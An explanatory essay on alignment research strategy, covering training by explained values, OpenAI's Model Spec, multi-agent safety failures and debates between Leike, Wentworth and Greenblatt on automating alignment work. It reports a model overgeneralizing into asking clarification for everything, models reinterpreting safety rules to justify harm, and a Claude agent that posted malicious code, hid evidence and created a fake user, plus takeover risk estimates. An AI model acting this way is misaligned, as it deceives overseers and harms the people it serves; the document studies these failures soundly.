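A team at Google DeepMind tried both stages, documents and chat examples, on its Gemini 3 Flash model. The chat examples improved behaviour on all of the team's safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data. The documents helped on most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Early versions of the model could list the traits described in the documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also trained one model to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each training example was reasonable, but the model generalised too broadly and began asking for clarification of everything, even "What is 1+1?".

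### Rules, reasons and OpenAI's Model Spec

If reasons help a model to generalize, developers might do better to explain a few principles than to write more rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, divided them into many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The evidence somewhat favours explanations, but it doesn't show that detailed rules are a mistake.

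OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company also dropped most of its rules about style and is testing new ways to teach the values because its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

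The change is smaller than it may sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the new one still made up of principles and rules of action. OpenAI's decision shows what one leading developer now thinks is worth trying, but it isn't evidence that models trained this way behave better.

### New situations and greater capability

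These experiments mostly test generality across situations, meaning whether training on one kind of case improves behaviour in another, in a model of about the same ability. Christiano uses "scalability" to mean generality across large rises in capability. A technique can have one kind of generality without the other. For example, his reward button works for many kinds of task but fails at all of them once the system can fool the user.

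The studies provide only a little evidence about more capable models. Chen and colleagues tried their methods on somewhat larger models, and also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the index the researchers used.

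A better experiment would apply the same technique, unchanged, to a series of increasingly capable models and see whether misbehaviour stayed low. The tests would have to get harder, since a stronger model may find new ways to cause harm or recognize that a honeypot is a test. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model released from Opus 4.5 onwards and has seen improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that the methods may become less effective or need to be modified as models become more capable.

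## When generalizing comes too early

Broad fixes did better than narrow ones in most of these experiments, but the researchers already knew which failure they wanted to prevent and how to measure it. People generalize too early when they try to solve a whole class of problems without knowing what belongs to it or having a way to attack it. Some critics add that alignment researchers don't need to solve the general problem themselves, or that there may be no single general problem to solve.

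### Guessing the class from a few cases

Kent Beck, a software engineer, recommends solving a more general problem as a way to get unstuck. His team at Lifeware had to calculate insurance premiums, which can be fiddly. Once they had a set of uncertain payments that they could combine freely, they could calculate premiums confidently and also design new products. But Beck warns that general work feels good and gives little feedback. A programmer can check one premium against a known answer, but an error in a theory of all premiums may stay hidden until somebody uses the theory. Beck therefore advises people to stay attached to the original problem and, once they have solved it, to think carefully before investing further.

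In *Mathematical Problems*, the mathematician David Hilbert (1900) said that people often fail to solve a problem because they haven't found the general standpoint from which it is one link in a chain of related problems. But he also thought that anyone who looks for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly looks in vain, and that specialization plays "a still more important part than generalization". People often fail, he said, because some easier problem hasn't been fully solved first. He used Fermat's claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2 to show how a special problem can lead to general ideas. According to Hilbert, this seemingly unimportant problem led Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers, and other mathematicians then generalized Kummer's results into a central part of number theory.

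Alignment developers may treat everything one model does as a single class. They mostly train and test a model as a lone assistant, and may assume that its good behaviour will carry over when several copies work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

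Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model. On the sepsis task, programs written by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer who had tried only Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task, or only Mythos Preview on the news task, would have concluded that good behaviour carries over from single agents to teams.

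Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others could. Each coder had one part of the program to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to see it miss sick patients. When they did see this, they were less likely to try to fix it. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, which shows that an explanation that fits one task very well may only partly fit another.

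Several sensible fixes also did not reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable fix, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole system, and one coder took charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

The best reply to this objection is to generalize in Hilbert's order, which means starting with definite problems and testing each extension. Srinivasan and colleagues did this. They began with known failures, looked for a mechanism, and then tried the successful fixes on a different kind of work, writing consulting proposals. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent did. Nobody yet knows how far this class extends, since all the models came from one company.

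### A problem that may be too hard

In 2021, Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that survives his worst-case method. This was not an estimate of the chance that AI will turn out well. Even if the search succeeded, he expected there to be far more practical work than theoretical work. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so he favoured doing both kinds of research at once.

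Those are poor odds if the same people could instead be making today's models safer. Christiano replies that even a failed search would probably expose the hard cases, simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable. Hilbert gives a precedent from physics. After failing to build a perpetual motion machine, people asked what must be true of the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible, which led to the law of conservation of energy.

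Alignment researchers might not get such a clean result, because a collection of failure stories doesn't prove that a problem has no solution. Christiano is hopeful partly because theorists in mathematics and computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. He describes the basis for his estimate as "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Hard cases would still help developers decide whether to build a system, if they were willing to stop.

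Hamming would have asked whether anyone had a reasonable attack. Christiano's method at least gives a researcher a next step, and the Alignment Research Center has estimators that work on random networks, though not yet on trained ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth invokes Hamming by name, but his advice fits Hamming's less well. He tells researchers to tackle the "Hamming problems", the hard parts of alignment, such as understanding agency and what goes on inside trained models. He describes these as obstacles that researchers keep running into and "have no idea how to solve".

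In *The Plan*, a 2025 update, Wentworth's group describes its work on natural latents, a mathematical account of concepts that different minds might share, as a "major foothold". But the group didn't yet know what the next one would be. Hamming would advise keeping the problem in mind and working on something else until an idea turns up.

Researchers can also narrow the class of problems until they have a way to attack it. Suppose a host wants to invite as many people as possible without inviting any two who know each other. Computer scientists have no fast method that works for every guest list. But if the acquaintances form a tree with no loops, the host can invite someone at the tip of a branch, cross off the one person that guest knows, and repeat. An alignment researcher might likewise assume that future systems will reason in text people can read. Their solution would then be reliable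 only while that assumption held.

### Leaving the rest to AI researchers

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that humans may not need to solve the whole alignment problem, and that a permanent solution may be beyond them. They could aim instead for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research and help align its more capable successors. Such a system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet. People would only have to recognize good ideas, which Leike thinks is much easier than coming up with them.

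The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends this plan by arguing that building an aligned, human-level AI researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher first and use its help to build the superintelligence. But they might be able to build only the researcher unaided, and its help could then make the superintelligence possible.

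Leike was more confident by January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly", and that a human-level automated alignment researcher was in sight. By then, Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team, and had passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. He also pointed to large improvements in 2025 on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. He agreed that nobody knew how to supervise systems whose work people can't understand, but thought researchers would understand a human-level system working in their own field.

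Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, also thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

Wentworth's main objection is to what he calls "slop", work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. An AI assistant might produce alignment research that impresses its users and then fails on a new kind of AI. In a 2025 exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, Wentworth argued that before people can safely hand over the work, they must be able to tell slop from good research and make sure that the AI's more powerful successors stay aligned. He considers these two problems the core of aligning a superintelligence. If so, Carlsmith's argument is still valid, but the indirect route saves very little work.

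Greenblatt replied that people don't have to judge the AI by its alignment research alone. They could test its judgment on other subjects and hand over the work if it proved good enough. He wasn't convinced that AI would need a new paradigm before that point. He thought that with careful work and many experiments, present methods might reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%. That would still be an enormous risk, but he could imagine a considerably lower figure.

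When sound proposals are rare, even a low error rate in review can let through more bad proposals than sound ones. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers approve all 10 but also mistakenly approve 5% of the rest. About 50 of the 60 approved proposals would then be bad. A second review with the same error rate would cut the 50 to two or three, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. In a comment on Leike's post, a reader argued that copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes. If both reviews made exactly the same mistakes, the second would catch none of the 50.

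One of Leike's own examples shows how a good result can mislead. He cited Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas as evidence that simple interventions work very well, but the model turned out to behave worse elsewhere. Leike could fairly answer that Anthropic's researchers did find the problem, and that this is how research is supposed to work, but Sonnet 4.5 was already in use by then.

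Carlsmith expects people to be better at checking empirical research, where experiments can expose a mistake, than conceptual research, which they can often check only by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. Even the border between easy and hard cases is uncertain. Leike counts scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks people struggle to judge, among the areas where researchers can measure progress, but Anthropic lists it among the tasks that are hard to supervise in its write-up of the study of ten alignment failures.

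An AI system may also deliberately deceive its reviewers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano described a case from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, hid the evidence from the project's maintainer, and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable.

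In the same lectures, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

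If Christiano is right about the timing, humans may not finish a general solution before they need one, which favours Leike's plan. By Patel's account, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will work out the solution while AI development is accelerating. But short timelines also leave less time to check what those AIs produce. Leike conceded in 2022 that a system able to help with alignment might speed up AI progress even more, and Carlsmith worries that researchers could have such a system and still run out of time. Wentworth considers lack of time a common excuse for avoiding the hard parts, though it is also a good reason to get help from AI.

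### Many small parts

Wentworth also argues that most small contributions to alignment will prove worthless unless they are useful with many possible solutions. In Wentworth's analogy, friends are planning a drive to a hotel in Los Angeles before online maps existed, and Alice is choosing the highway. If someone else plans a stretch of one highway in detail and Alice chooses another, that work is wasted.

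Greenblatt objected that many fields have no Alice, including medicine, education, computer chess and making AI more capable with current methods. In such fields, people improve many parts that interact in simple ways, and the gains mostly multiply. If ten parts each become 10% better, the whole becomes 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as good. Wentworth replied that people in these fields have already solved the big central problems, so only small ones remain. If one unsolved part limits the whole system, improving the other nine doesn't improve the whole.

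A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion thought the answer depends on the timescale. Over decades, robotics looks like the sum of many improvements in parts such as gearboxes, motors and processors, but in any five-year period one or two of these tend to hold the rest back. Alignment may also be a mixture of improvements that add up and bottlenecks that limit the rest. In the sepsis experiment, a safety lead raised the teams' scores by 26 points on average and a safety document by 15. Together they added 32 points, more than either did alone but less than the sum.

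Even if the field faces one central choice, a researcher can bet on how it will turn out. Suppose one piece of work is worth 1 if the field takes a particular route and nothing otherwise, while another is worth 0.5 on any route. If the particular route has a 65% chance, the specialized work has an expected value of 0.65, which is better than the general work. At 10%, its expected value is 0.1, and the general work is five times as good. The two are equal at 50%. A reader made a similar point with the 65% figure, and Wentworth agreed that such a bet is reasonable for anyone who knows that much. Choosing between specialized and general work is harder when nobody can even list the routes.

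A bet that looks bad for one person can also be good for the field as a whole. Suppose exactly one of ten routes will be taken, each has a 10% chance, and ten researchers each prepare for a different one. Nine will waste their time, but the field is certain to get work worth 1. If all ten did general work instead and came up with the same idea, the field would get only 0.5. If they came up with ten different ideas whose benefits added up, it would get 5. Specializing therefore makes most sense when general ideas are scarce and researchers know the possible routes.
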